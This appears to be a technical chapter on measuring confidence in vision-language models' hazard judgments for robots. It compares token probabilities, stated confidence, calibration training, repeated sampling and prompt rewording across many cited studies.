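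Even Qwen2.5-VL's positive correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because its accuracy came mostly from safe frames. On camera input it scored between 71.7% and 73.4%. Of the 34,912 frames, 24,996 were safe, so always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%. Only 19 of the 96 configurations scored higher than that, all of them with Qwen2.5-VL. With 32 camera frames, the model recognised 91.7% of the safe frames, 30.9% of the potentially unsafe ones and none of the unsafe ones. About nine in ten of its correct answers were therefore on safe frames, so the correlation mostly reflects how well confidence identifies safe frames.

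No configuration recognised more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%), so it matters whether confidence was low on the unsafe frames in particular. A correlation pooled over all frames cannot show this, because so few of them are unsafe. Testing a safety filter requires comparing the distribution of the "unsafe" probability on truly unsafe frames with its distribution on safe ones. A model that never ranks "unsafe" first might still give it a probability of 0.2 near a collision and 0.01 in an empty corridor, and a low cut-off would then catch the hazard.

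The models had some ability to tell the three classes apart. Qwen2.5-VL's average F1 score across the classes was between 41% and 45%, compared with 28% for a program that always answers "safe". The F1 score for a class combines the share of its cases that the model found with the share of the model's labels for that class that were right. Farooq and colleagues also counted any "potentially unsafe" answer before one of 86 unsafe events as a warning. InternVL, the model with the least trustworthy confidence, did best on this measure, and in one camera-only configuration it gave a warning before 84 of the 86 events. But even with the most generous time window, only 18 of those warnings came at a useful moment, while 51 came too early and 15 too late. A model that often answers "potentially unsafe" will score well on this measure whether or not it recognises the danger.

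Farooq and colleagues define their confidence scores but do not explain how they got the three class probabilities from the models' tokens. A tokeniser can easily split the labels "unsafe" and "potentially unsafe" into several tokens, so the method of reading the probabilities could account for some of the difference between models. Farooq and colleagues treat the correlations as descriptions rather than statistical tests because neighbouring frames are so alike. The result about unsafe frames comes from the answers alone, so none of this affects it.

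### Longer answers and a second query

Some answers, such as the name of the object in danger, don't fit in one token. The simplest score for these is the product of the token probabilities, which is the probability of that exact wording. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so eight tokens at 0.9 each score only 0.43. It also penalises answers that have synonyms, because "laptop", "computer" and "notebook" split the probability of one idea between them. This effect is called surface form competition.

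The mean token probability does not shrink with length, but filler words can hide a low probability on the word that matters. If the answer is "The movement is unsafe" and the four words have probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.55, the mean is 0.88, even though "unsafe" has only 0.55. When a hazard judgment is inside a sentence, it is better to find the word that states the judgment and read its probability alone.

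A third method asks the model to check its own answer. The software sends the picture again with the question and the first answer, adds "Is the given answer correct? Answer yes or no", and reads the next token. The confidence is

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

This turns an answer of any length into a closed question, so synonyms no longer compete.

Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, compared the three methods on three early open VLMs, using 5,000 questions that required common sense about a picture. The second query had the lowest calibration error for BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, and the mean token probability had the lowest for LLaVA-1.5. These models are now old, so the useful finding is that no method was best for all three. An engineer has to compare the methods on the model the robot will use.

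Their results also show that recalibration does little for selective accuracy. They fitted Platt scaling to the second query on another 12,000 examples, then measured how many questions a system could answer while aiming for an error rate of at most 20%. BLIP2 answered 24.1% of questions before recalibration and 21.9% after, and InstructBLIP answered 57.7% and 56.6%. At a 10% limit, BLIP2 answered fewer than 4% of questions and withheld 94% of its correct answers. If the confidence scores rank answers poorly, a strict limit makes a robot refer nearly every question to a person.

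The second query can also pick up a general tendency to agree, which asking about the opposite answer as well would reveal. If the model gives 0.9 to "Yes, the movement is unsafe" and 0.8 to "No, it is safe", most of the 0.9 is agreement with whatever the prompt contains.

### Answers after a chain of reasoning

Many VLMs now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the final token's probability means. If the reasoning ends with something like "so the cup will pass over the keyboard, which is dangerous", the model gives "Yes" a probability near 1, because any other answer would contradict that reasoning. This probability doesn't reflect doubt in the earlier steps, such as whether the cup held water.

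The probability that the robot needs is an average over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that the model might have written for the input $x$:

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{Yes} \mid x, r)$$

The probability of the last token is only $P(\text{Yes} \mid x, r)$ for the one chain that the model sampled. Suppose six chains in ten lead to "Yes" with a final probability of 0.99, and the other four lead to "No" with 0.99. Each chain gives its own answer a probability of 0.99, but the average probability of "Yes" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. The navigation system CORE would have this problem too, because the probabilities of the regions its VLM lists would mostly reflect the justification written before them.

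The engineer can avoid this problem by turning reasoning off and reading the answer's probability directly, though this may reduce accuracy on harder scenes. In tests by Byun and colleagues, an answer to a closed question took about 3 tokens without reasoning and 146 with it, and reasoning did little to improve calibration. Sampling several chains and averaging their final probabilities estimates the sum above, but it multiplies the compute. The engineer can also let the model reason, then send the finished answer without the reasoning in a separate yes/no query.

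### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

With an open-weights model, an engineer can read every token's probability at every step. Commercial providers control the interface to their models, and by late 2026 the main ones had restricted access to these probabilities.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI recommends for visual reasoning, do offer it. Developers had trouble with the earlier GPT-5 series even with reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that several models returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives failed.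 Another later got twenty alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

The chosen token's probability alone is still useful for a closed question. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.81, "No" can have at most 0.19, so the normalised confidence in "Yes" is at least 0.81. But the engineer can't calculate the exact figure or check how much probability fell outside the options.

Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). When a developer later asked why they were missing from newer models (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply on Google's forum was that the 3.X models no longer return them, and that this is intended. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that a working program began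 to fail from one day to the next. A robot that depends on log-probabilities needs a fallback in case they suddenly become unavailable.

Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's software library. The Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the service silently ignores most unsupported settings. A program written for OpenAI's models could therefore run without error and never receive a confidence, so it should treat an empty field as a failure instead of filling in a default value.

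## Asking the model to state its confidence

When an interface returns no log-probabilities, stated confidence is the only one of the five signals available from a single query. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, give the rise of closed, text-only models as a reason for studying stated confidence. But the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its output, and only testing can show whether it matches how often the answers are right.

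### Prompt, scale and parsing

For the cup and the laptop, the prompt could read: "Is this movement unsafe? Answer Yes or No. On the next line write 'Confidence: N', where N is the chance out of 100 that your answer is right." The program finds the word "Confidence", reads the integer after it and divides by 100. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, use almost the same format and cap the reply at 12 tokens, so the confidence score adds very little delay.

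The program can also wait for the model's answer and then ask, in a second turn, how likely that answer is to be right. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, does this on a scale of 0 to 100 and takes the first integer in the reply. A second turn requires another call, but the request for a number can't change an answer the model has already given.

The scale limits how precisely the model can state its confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses whole numbers from 0 to 10, so the model can't state a confidence between 0.9 and 1. That rules out a threshold such as the 1-in-100 chance of ruin that justifies a detour, which a scale of 0 to 100 can just barely represent. With an open-weights model, the engineer can get finer values from a coarse scale by averaging the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.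 If the model gives 0.6 to "9", 0.3 to "8" and 0.1 to "5", the expected confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83.

Parsing errors can be hard to notice. On a scale of 0 to 100, "0.9" probably means 90%, but a program that takes the first integer will read it as 0. The same program will read "There are 2 cups, confidence 85" as 2. The program can avoid both mistakes by searching for a fixed marker and rejecting anything other than an integer from 0 to 100. With two options, a number below 50 is also suspect. "Yes, 30" implies a 70% chance that "No" is right, so the model should have answered "No", unless the 30 is the chance of a spill. The program should treat that reply as a failed query because either the answer or the number could be wrong.

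Models sometimes give no confidence number. Fauzan and Surya tested five small models, and one of them, SmolVLM2-2.2B, never gave a readable number, so they recorded its confidence as missing. Zhang dropped the 4–11% of cases without a number, which is reasonable when comparing signals but not when estimating how a robot will perform. The robot still has to act in those cases, and they may be harder than average. It could repeat the query once and, if it still gets no number, hold still or call a person. The test report should count the missing cases against the signal. Interfaces that force the output into a fixed template will always supply a number, but that number may be no more informative than a default value.

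A designer can also offer a third option, such as "I cannot tell", instead of asking for a confidence number. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that prompting models to abstain made them much more reliable on natural images, but not on specialised ones such as galaxies. How often models abstain also depends on how the question is asked. When Fauzan and Surya asked which of four objects was in a heavily fogged picture, four of their models chose "I cannot tell" 85–97% of the time. When they asked whether the object was, say, a bicycle, the same models chose it at most 10% of the time, although their accuracy was only 51–55%. In the thickest fog, the models they examined answered "No" to nearly everything. If "No" means "not unsafe", that answer would let the cup pass over the laptop.

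### A comparison on robot images

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*, compared stated confidence with token probability on pictures from a robot arm. In their system, KnowLoop, a VLM looks at a photograph after each step of a task and judges whether the step succeeded. This is also a closed question about a tabletop scene, though not a hazard judgment. The team collected 142 images, 72 of successes and 70 of failures, from five manipulation tasks, such as putting a sponge in a drawer or closing the drawer.

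One study tested three prompts on LLaVA, an early open VLM. The first described the expected state and asked whether the picture matched it. The second had the model analyse the spatial relations between the objects, then asked the same question. The third listed all the steps of the plan and asked which should come next, and any choice other than the planned next step counted as a report of failure. To state its confidence, the model had to answer in the form "I am X% certain that the answer is Y".

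The main measure was selective AUC, the area under the curve of accuracy as the system drops more of its least confident answers. Dropping answers at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so an uninformative confidence signal gives a selective AUC about equal to the accuracy on all answers.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Selective AUC, token probability | Selective AUC, entropy | Selective AUC, stated confidence | Replies with a usable number |
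|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with expected state | 57.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 46.2% |
| Analyse spatial relations first | 66.0% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 68.9% |
| Choose the next step | 29.2% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 58.5% |

Token probability and entropy match in the first two rows because they rank yes/no answers identically. They raise the area modestly with the first prompt, from 0.575 to 0.65, and only from 0.66 to 0.68 with the second. Stated confidence did worse than a useless signal, with areas of 0.44 and 0.50 for the first two prompts, against accuracies of 57.1% and 59.0% among replies with a number. So answers with higher stated confidence tended to be wrong more often. With the first prompt, only about a quarter of all attempts (0.462 × 0.571) produced both a right answer and a number.

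The comparison favours token probability, but it is weak evidence. The model's accuracy was 57.5%, and always answering "success" would have scored 51%. The reported percentages also fit 106 test cases better than 142 (57.5% is 61 out of 106, and no whole number out of 142 gives it). With 106 cases, the 95% interval for the accuracy is 48% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that can barely do the task may have little information about its own errors, however its confidence is measured. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) supports this. It tested 8 uncertainty methods on 12 VLMs that answered medical questions, and found that the quality of the estimates depended more on the model's accuracy than on the method, and was worst where the model was weakest. The LLaVA result is therefore little guide to how well stated confidence would work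 in a model that gets 95% of such pictures right.

In the real-robot tests, Zheng and colleagues had the robot ask a person for help whenever entropy exceeded 0.6. Success on the three tasks rose from 30%, 50% and 10% with LLaVA alone to 70%, 80% and 70%. But people made 22–32% of the success judgments in those runs, while the LLaVA baseline had no help. Accuracy on the judgments the robot made alone also rose, from 26–58% to 76–81%, so entropy probably identified some of the incorrect ones. A baseline that asked for help equally often, but at random, would have shown how much of the gain came from using entropy to choose when to ask.

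### Overconfidence across models and tasks

Early tests of commercial VLMs also found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision hard questions about 39 private photographs taken in Japan, such as how many octopuses were in a picture. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 62.6%. Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time, with an average of 88.4%.

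Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also introduced a net calibration error, which is ECE without the absolute value, so that negative values mean overconfidence. Overconfident and underconfident bins cancel out, and the measure reduces to average accuracy minus average confidence. It was about −11 points for GPT-4V and −38 for Gemini. For hazard judgments, computing it separately for "safe" and "unsafe" answers would be useful. They also cautioned that a model that always gives high numbers looks well calibrated on any task it is good at, which might explain GPT-4's good results on text questions. The same doubt applies to most later studies.

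Xuan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, covering images, video, factual questions and mathematics. They sorted the models into three types. Instruction-tuned models answer without special training in long reasoning. Text-reasoning models write out a chain of thought. Visual-reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were the only ones tested, also work on the image as they reason, for example by enlarging part of it. The table gives results for the four OpenAI models on MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions about images, and MathVista, which tests mathematics with diagrams.

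| Model | Type | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVista accuracy | MathVista ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | visual reasoning | 73.7% | 0.047 | 50.0% | 0.242 |
| o4-mini | visual reasoning | 68.7% | 0.174 | 48.5% | 0.388 |
| o1 | text reasoning | 70.4% | 0.245 | 46.7% | 0.474 |
| GPT-4.1 | instruction-tuned | 65.0% | 0.321 | 47.9% | 0.485 |

The MathVista columns are more informative because all four models were right about half the time but differed by a factor of two in ECE, so better answers can't explain the gap. OpenAI has not published how it trained o3, so the reason for its advantage is unknown. Two models from one company are also weak evidence for a general rule about visual reasoning. Both have newer successors, which an engineer would have to test separately. The main comparison reports calibration but not ranking, so it doesn't show whether o3's stated confidence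 could be used to identify its errors.

They also tested models on IsoBench, which presents the same problem either as a picture or as text, such as a graph of a function or its formula. Averaged over its tasks, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.216 with pictures and 0.131 with text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 0.431 and 0.200. o3 was better calibrated with pictures, at 0.037 compared with 0.081 for text. This suggests that for most models, good calibration on written descriptions of hazards would not carry over to a robot's camera images.

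Xuan and colleagues then tried to improve the numbers by changing the prompt. Top-K prompting has the model list several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and keeps the answer with the highest confidence. Their own two-stage method first has the model describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description, then asks it the real question with that rating in its context.

| Prompt | ECE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ECE, Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
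|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, answer and number in one turn | 0.467 | 0.431 |
| Top-K | 0.462 | 0.447 |
| Number in a second turn | 0.436 | 0.402 |
| Description and its confidence first | 0.424 | 0.365 |

The two-stage prompt did best, and it also raised the larger model's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. It suits hazard judgments because a robot could ask how sure the model is that the cup holds water before asking about the danger. But an ECE of 0.365 is still very poor. Fauzan and Surya got a similar result when they tried three wordings of the request, including one that told the model to give a low number if the picture was unclear. The wording changed the average confidence, but confidence didn't follow accuracy under any of them. Recalibration on labelled cases lowers ECE far more than prompting does, as Byun and colleagues found with Platt scaling on medical images.

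### Training separate confidences for seeing and reasoning

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, changed the model instead of the prompt. Their argument is that one number mixes two kinds of failure. A model may misread the picture, or read it correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. They trained Qwen3-VL models to write a description of the image and a chain of reasoning, and to give each part its own confidence from 0 to 10. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

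$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score than an ordinary average does. A visual confidence of 0.4 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 have a harmonic mean of 0.55 and an ordinary average of 0.65. The probability that both parts are right is lower still, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, if the second score assumes a correct reading of the picture.

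The training used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a higher reward. One part of the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another subtracts the squared difference between the overall confidence and that 1 or 0, a penalty known as the Brier score. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the stated confidence is $c$, the expected penalty is

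$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

This is smallest when $c = p$, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right.

The visual confidence needs its own target, but nobody had labelled the descriptions as right or wrong, so Xiao and colleagues built a substitute from two measurements. They hid a random 80% of the image and measured how much the description's token probabilities changed, reasoning that if they barely changed, the description did not depend on the image. They also measured the entropy of the description's tokens. The target is high when the change is large and the entropy is low. To check the substitute, they had a Gemini model judge 1,500 image descriptions. It separated the good descriptions from the bad with an AUROC of 0.746, so it is useful but noisy.

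Across thirteen benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, the training lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763. Those gains are relative to the untrained model, however, and the best rival training method reached an ECE of 0.167. Accuracy also rose from 0.516 to 0.727, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence stays the same. If the untrained model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.94, and the higher accuracy alone would have cut the gap to about 0.21.

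Splitting the confidence in two did little by itself. When Xiao and colleagues added the split to the rival method without the visual target, ECE went from 0.167 to 0.164 and AUROC fell slightly. The gains came with the visual target, so an engineer who only prompts for two numbers shouldn't expect the same improvement.

They also removed the images from a set of mathematics questions, so that the model could not know the answers. The untrained model's average confidence was 0.93 with the images and 0.70 without them. After training, it was 0.83 with the images and 0.22 without them. The lower confidence without images is an improvement for a robot whose camera fails.

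### Does the number depend on the reasoning?

Yang and colleagues tested the untrained and VL-Calibration versions of the same models and reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested in three ways whether the stated confidence responds to the reasoning before it.

They replaced one part of the text at a time (the image description, the reasoning or the answer) with a different version and compared the probabilities the model gave to each number from 0 to 10. With the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, these probabilities stayed nearly the same in about 40% of cases when the description was replaced and in 58–72% when the answer was replaced. After calibration training, the figures rose to 82–90% for the description and 78–89% for the answer, so the trained model's confidence depended less on the text.

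They also hid a growing share of the reasoning from the model. Confidence fell a little as the hidden share rose to 75%, then went back up when they hid all the reasoning. They also looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the untrained model's reasoning texts and 57.2% of the trained model's. Confidence was not systematically lower just after such a phrase than just before it.

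To measure how much the reasoning raised confidence, they subtracted the average confidence without the reasoning from the average with it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.043 before calibration training and −0.012 after, while ECE improved from 0.432 to 0.116 on the same ten benchmarks. ECE doesn't measure whether confidence depends on the reasoning, because a model can score well by learning how often it gets each kind of question right.

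Both results can be true because the two papers measure different things. Xiao and colleagues show that training makes the model's stated confidence a better predictor of correctness on questions like those in their benchmarks. The AUROC of 0.76 means that this confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, in addition to matching average accuracy. Yang and colleagues show that the model does not arrive at its stated confidence by checking its written argument. The confidence may instead reflect the question, the image and how hard such questions usually are. One could object that this is harmless, since the written reasoning may not have produced the answer.

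A confidence that tracks question difficulty can rank answers well on a benchmark, which mixes easy and hard questions. It is probably less useful to a robot that asks the same question about a cup and a laptop hundreds of times, because the difficulty varies much less. Insensitivity to the answer is a more basic fault. If the stated confidence stays at 0.9 when "safe" replaces "unsafe", the two probabilities add up to 1.8, although they should not exceed 1 in total. An engineer can check any model for this by asking it to rate both answers. Yang and colleagues tested mostly mathematics questions, on Qwen3-VL models and one InternVL model whose language part also comes from the Qwen family, so the results may differ for hazard questions.

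Zhang similarly found that high stated confidence did not indicate that a model had used the relevant part of the image. He blurred the part each question was about and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. On yes/no questions about which objects were present, the size of this change had almost no correlation with stated confidence in any of six VLMs (between −0.08 and 0.05).

### Stated confidence as testimony

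*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) argues that calibration is the wrong test for a model's stated confidence. The paper holds that calibration suits measurements, such as token probabilities, but that a sentence like "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, and people judge witnesses by more than their past accuracy. It proposes three standards: confidence should fall when evidence appears against the answer (defeater-sensitivity), fit the reasons given for it, and agree across words and images.

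As an illustration, the paper tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items, adding noise, covering part of the picture, or challenging the model's answer with or without a reason. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the images were mildly degraded, its confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited grew weaker. The test shows that this happens, but 30 items are too few to estimate how often.

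The robot still needs calibration despite this argument, because its safety filter can't use reasons, only a number with a known error rate. Recalibrating on the robot's own labelled scenes can supply such a number, whatever kind of statement the model's stated confidence is, as long as that confidence varies with correctness and new scenes stay similar to the labelled ones.

A model's stated reasons are also poor evidence on their own. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* suggests that the reasons and the stated confidence can be nearly independent. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) casts doubt on the reasons themselves. When researchers swapped the image for a similar one just as the model wrote that it was looking at the figure again, models mostly failed to notice, and accuracy fell by up to 60%. A robot that trusts an answer because it comes with a plausible account of the scene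 could be misled in the same way.

The standards are still useful as tests, because calibration on past cases doesn't show whether the model's confidence will stay accurate when conditions change. Testing defeater-sensitivity takes few labels. An engineer can take a scene that the model calls "safe" with confidence 95, cover the cup with a cloth to hide its contents, and ask again. The confidence should drop. If the engineer then restores the scene and adds only the words "Are you sure?", the confidence should stay at 95. If it stays at 95 with the cup covered, or falls because of the added words alone, it isn't following the evidence, even if the model's ECE on the test set was low.

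## Repeating and rewording the question

Covering the cup tests whether the model's stated confidence responds to a change in the scene. An engineer can also keep the scene the same, ask again, and check whether the answer changes. Self-consistency sampling asks the identical question several times with random sampling, while a prompt ensemble rewords the question without changing its meaning. Neither method uses the model's stated confidence.

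### Sampling the same question

The program sends the picture and the closed question $n$ times, extracts "Yes" or "No" from each reply, and counts. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, give the usual formula, which is the share of answers that match the majority answer $A^*$:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_k = A^*]$$

Here $a_k$ is the answer in sample $k$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. If three of ten answers are "unsafe", the verdict is "safe" with confidence 0.7. The program should also store the 0.3 for "unsafe", since a designer may want to slow the arm whenever a sizeable minority of answers are "unsafe".

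The share of replies that agree depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0 the replies are practically identical, so the share is always 1. At temperature 1 the software draws from the model's own probabilities. A temperature in between raises the probability of the most likely answer. If "Yes" has probability 0.70, it will appear in about 77% of samples at temperature 0.7 and 84% at 0.5.

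Top-p sampling can distort the share further. It keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) drew ten samples at temperature 0.7 with $p = 0.9$. On a yes/no question, those settings discard the less likely option whenever the other has an original probability above about 0.82. All ten samples then agree, so an answer at 0.83 looks as certain as one at 0.999. A temperature of 1 with top-p off is a better starting point for measuring confidence.

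If the model answers in a single token without reasoning first, sampling only estimates a probability that the model has already computed. When log-probabilities are available, it is better to read that probability directly, because the vote share is a noisier estimate of it. Sampling is useful when the interface hides log-probabilities or when the model reasons before it answers. In the second case, each sample contains a new chain of reasoning, so the share of "Yes" answers estimates the probability of "Yes" averaged over chains, whereas the answer token's probability depends on a single chain.

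Welch and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, with and without a prompt that asked for reasoning, using four benchmarks: knowledge questions about photographs, visual mathematics, expert-level exam questions and pet breed recognition. They scored how well each signal ranked answers, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Without reasoning, the token-based scores often ranked answers best. With reasoning, their rankings became substantially worse, even on benchmarks where accuracy improved, while agreement over ten samples stayed reliable. A version of the model trained to reason showed the same pattern more strongly, and so did three other models with the reasoning prompt.

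They trace this to the effect described earlier, in which the final token's probability mostly reflects the reasoning before it. In one example, the model measured a length as 3 inches when the correct answer was 2, and the probability of "3" rose as the reasoning converged on it. None of the benchmarks included questions about hazards, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

### What ten samples can show

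With ten samples, the share of "unsafe" answers can only move in steps of 0.1. It is also noisy. If each draw has a 0.6 chance of being "unsafe", the majority will be "safe" about 17% of the time, and the vote will tie another 20% of the time. An odd number of samples avoids ties, or the program can count a tie as "unsafe".

Unanimous answers are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose all ten answers are "safe", and let $r$ be the chance that a new sample would differ. The chance of ten agreeing answers is $(1-r)^{10}$, which falls to 5% when

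$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

If a model gives the same answer ten times, the chance of a different answer on each draw could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit falls slowly as the number of samples grows.

| Samples, all in agreement | Possible counts of "unsafe" | 95% upper limit on the chance of a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 45% |
| 10 | 11 | 26% |
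| 20 | 21 | 14% |
| 100 | 101 | 3% |
| 300 | 301 | 1% |

A program should never convert ten agreeing answers into a confidence of 1. For a question with two options, a simple correction is to add one imaginary vote to each, which turns 10 out of 10 into 11/12, or 0.92. The correction changes the reported confidence but not the order of the cases, so recalibration on labelled cases can replace it.

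The coarse scale is a particular problem at the top, where a safety threshold would sit. Mann and colleagues found that unanimous answers were right 90.8% of the time, with a 95% interval of 88.4% to 92.8%. About one in eleven was wrong, and a designer cannot set a stricter threshold than unanimity. Ten samples of such a model therefore cannot meet the 1-in-100 rule for a detour around the laptop. Ties in vote share also make conformal prediction sets coarser.

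### Free-text answers

If the prompt asks what could go wrong, ten replies may use ten different wordings for two ideas. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the replies by meaning before it measures their variety. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it for language models in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. As Welch and colleagues describe the method, a separate language model decides which replies mean the same thing. If $p(c)$ is the share of replies in group $c$, the uncertainty is

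$$U = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose six of ten replies say that water could spill on the laptop, three say that the cup could hit the screen, and one says that nothing could go wrong. The entropy over these three groups is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten replies belonged to one group and 2.30 if each had its own.

The result depends on how the replies are grouped. The usual test groups two replies only if each implies the other. "Water could spill on the laptop" implies "Liquid could reach the electronics", but the reverse doesn't hold if there is also a phone on the table. Under a strict test, the two replies would be separated and count as uncertainty, even though they agree about the danger. The test also treats "spill" and "hit the screen" as just as different as "spill" and "nothing could go wrong". For a robot, it makes more sense to group replies by the constraint they imply. The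 spill and the collision both rule out the space above the laptop, so nine of the ten replies would support the pair (laptop, above).

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Mann and colleagues tested three open VLMs with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They compared agreement against other signals on 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture. The questions came from an adversarial set designed to make models report objects that aren't there.

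| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Agreement over ten samples | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The numbers are AUROCs for error detection. Agreement did far better than token probability, which was barely better than random. The classifier beat agreement on two of the models, but it needs open weights and labelled cases, so only some robots could use it instead of the five signals.

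The gap between token probability and agreement is hard to explain on yes/no questions. If the answer is one token, both signals derive from the same probability, and sampling can only add noise. Part of the gap may come from how the study read the probability, for example if it did not normalise over "Yes" and "No" or if the replies contained other words. On everyday questions about photographs, token probability reached an AUROC of 0.89 for PaliGemma. Ferdous found 0.95 for token probability in another small VLM. The result is good evidence that agreement helps identify errors, but weak evidence that it does so better than a carefully extracted token probability.

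### Errors that every sample shares

If the cup is opaque and the model wrongly treats it as empty, all the samples are likely to repeat the mistake and answer "safe", because they start from the same picture, weights and wording. Ten matching answers then mean that the mistake is stable. Sampling detects errors only when the model sometimes gives the right answer.

A standard decomposition in statistics makes this precise. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply it to vision-language-action models, which take an image and an instruction and output robot motions. If $a$ is the output for input $x$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the total variance is

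$$\text{Var}(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\text{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)\big] + \text{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, \theta)\big]$$

Repeated sampling uses one set of weights, so it can measure only the randomness that remains when the weights are fixed. It cannot measure how much the typical output would change under other weights that fit the training data about as well. That change is large when the training data contains little information about the case at hand.

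Lee and Har estimated the second term by adding small random changes to some of a policy's weights. They predicted failures in simulation from the disagreement among the motions of the original policy and four altered copies, holding the sampling noise constant. As a control, they drew five ordinary samples from the unaltered policy. Altered weights did better on average, but sampling was almost as good in one set of tasks with rearranged objects, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.96. In another set, where the policy succeeded only 21% of the time, sampling fell to 0.48, no better than random, while altered weights still reached 0.64.

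These figures are for robot motions and may not hold for hazard judgments. The method also needs open weights. An engineer without them can vary something else, such as the wording of the question or, at greater cost, the model.

### Choosing the rewordings

If log-probabilities are available, the simplest way to combine the answers of a prompt ensemble is to average the normalised probability of "unsafe" over the wordings. Suppose five wordings give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.66, but the vote share is 4/5, or 0.8, because it ignores how close each answer was. The standard deviation across the wordings, here 0.21, is also useful. If all five wordings gave between 0.64 and 0.68, the average could be the same with almost no spread, and the doubt would probably concern the scene, so a better view of the cup might help. A wide spread means that the verdict depends on phrasing,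 so another photograph may not settle it. Some conformal prediction methods also use the variability of a score in this way.

The wordings must all have the same meaning, which is hard to ensure. "Could this movement damage anything?" has a lower threshold for "Yes" than "Is this movement unsafe?", and "Is this movement likely to cause damage?" has a different threshold from both. If the arm spills water on one trip in fifty, the correct answers are "Yes", "Yes" and "No", so a model that gets all three right will look uncertain because its answers differ.

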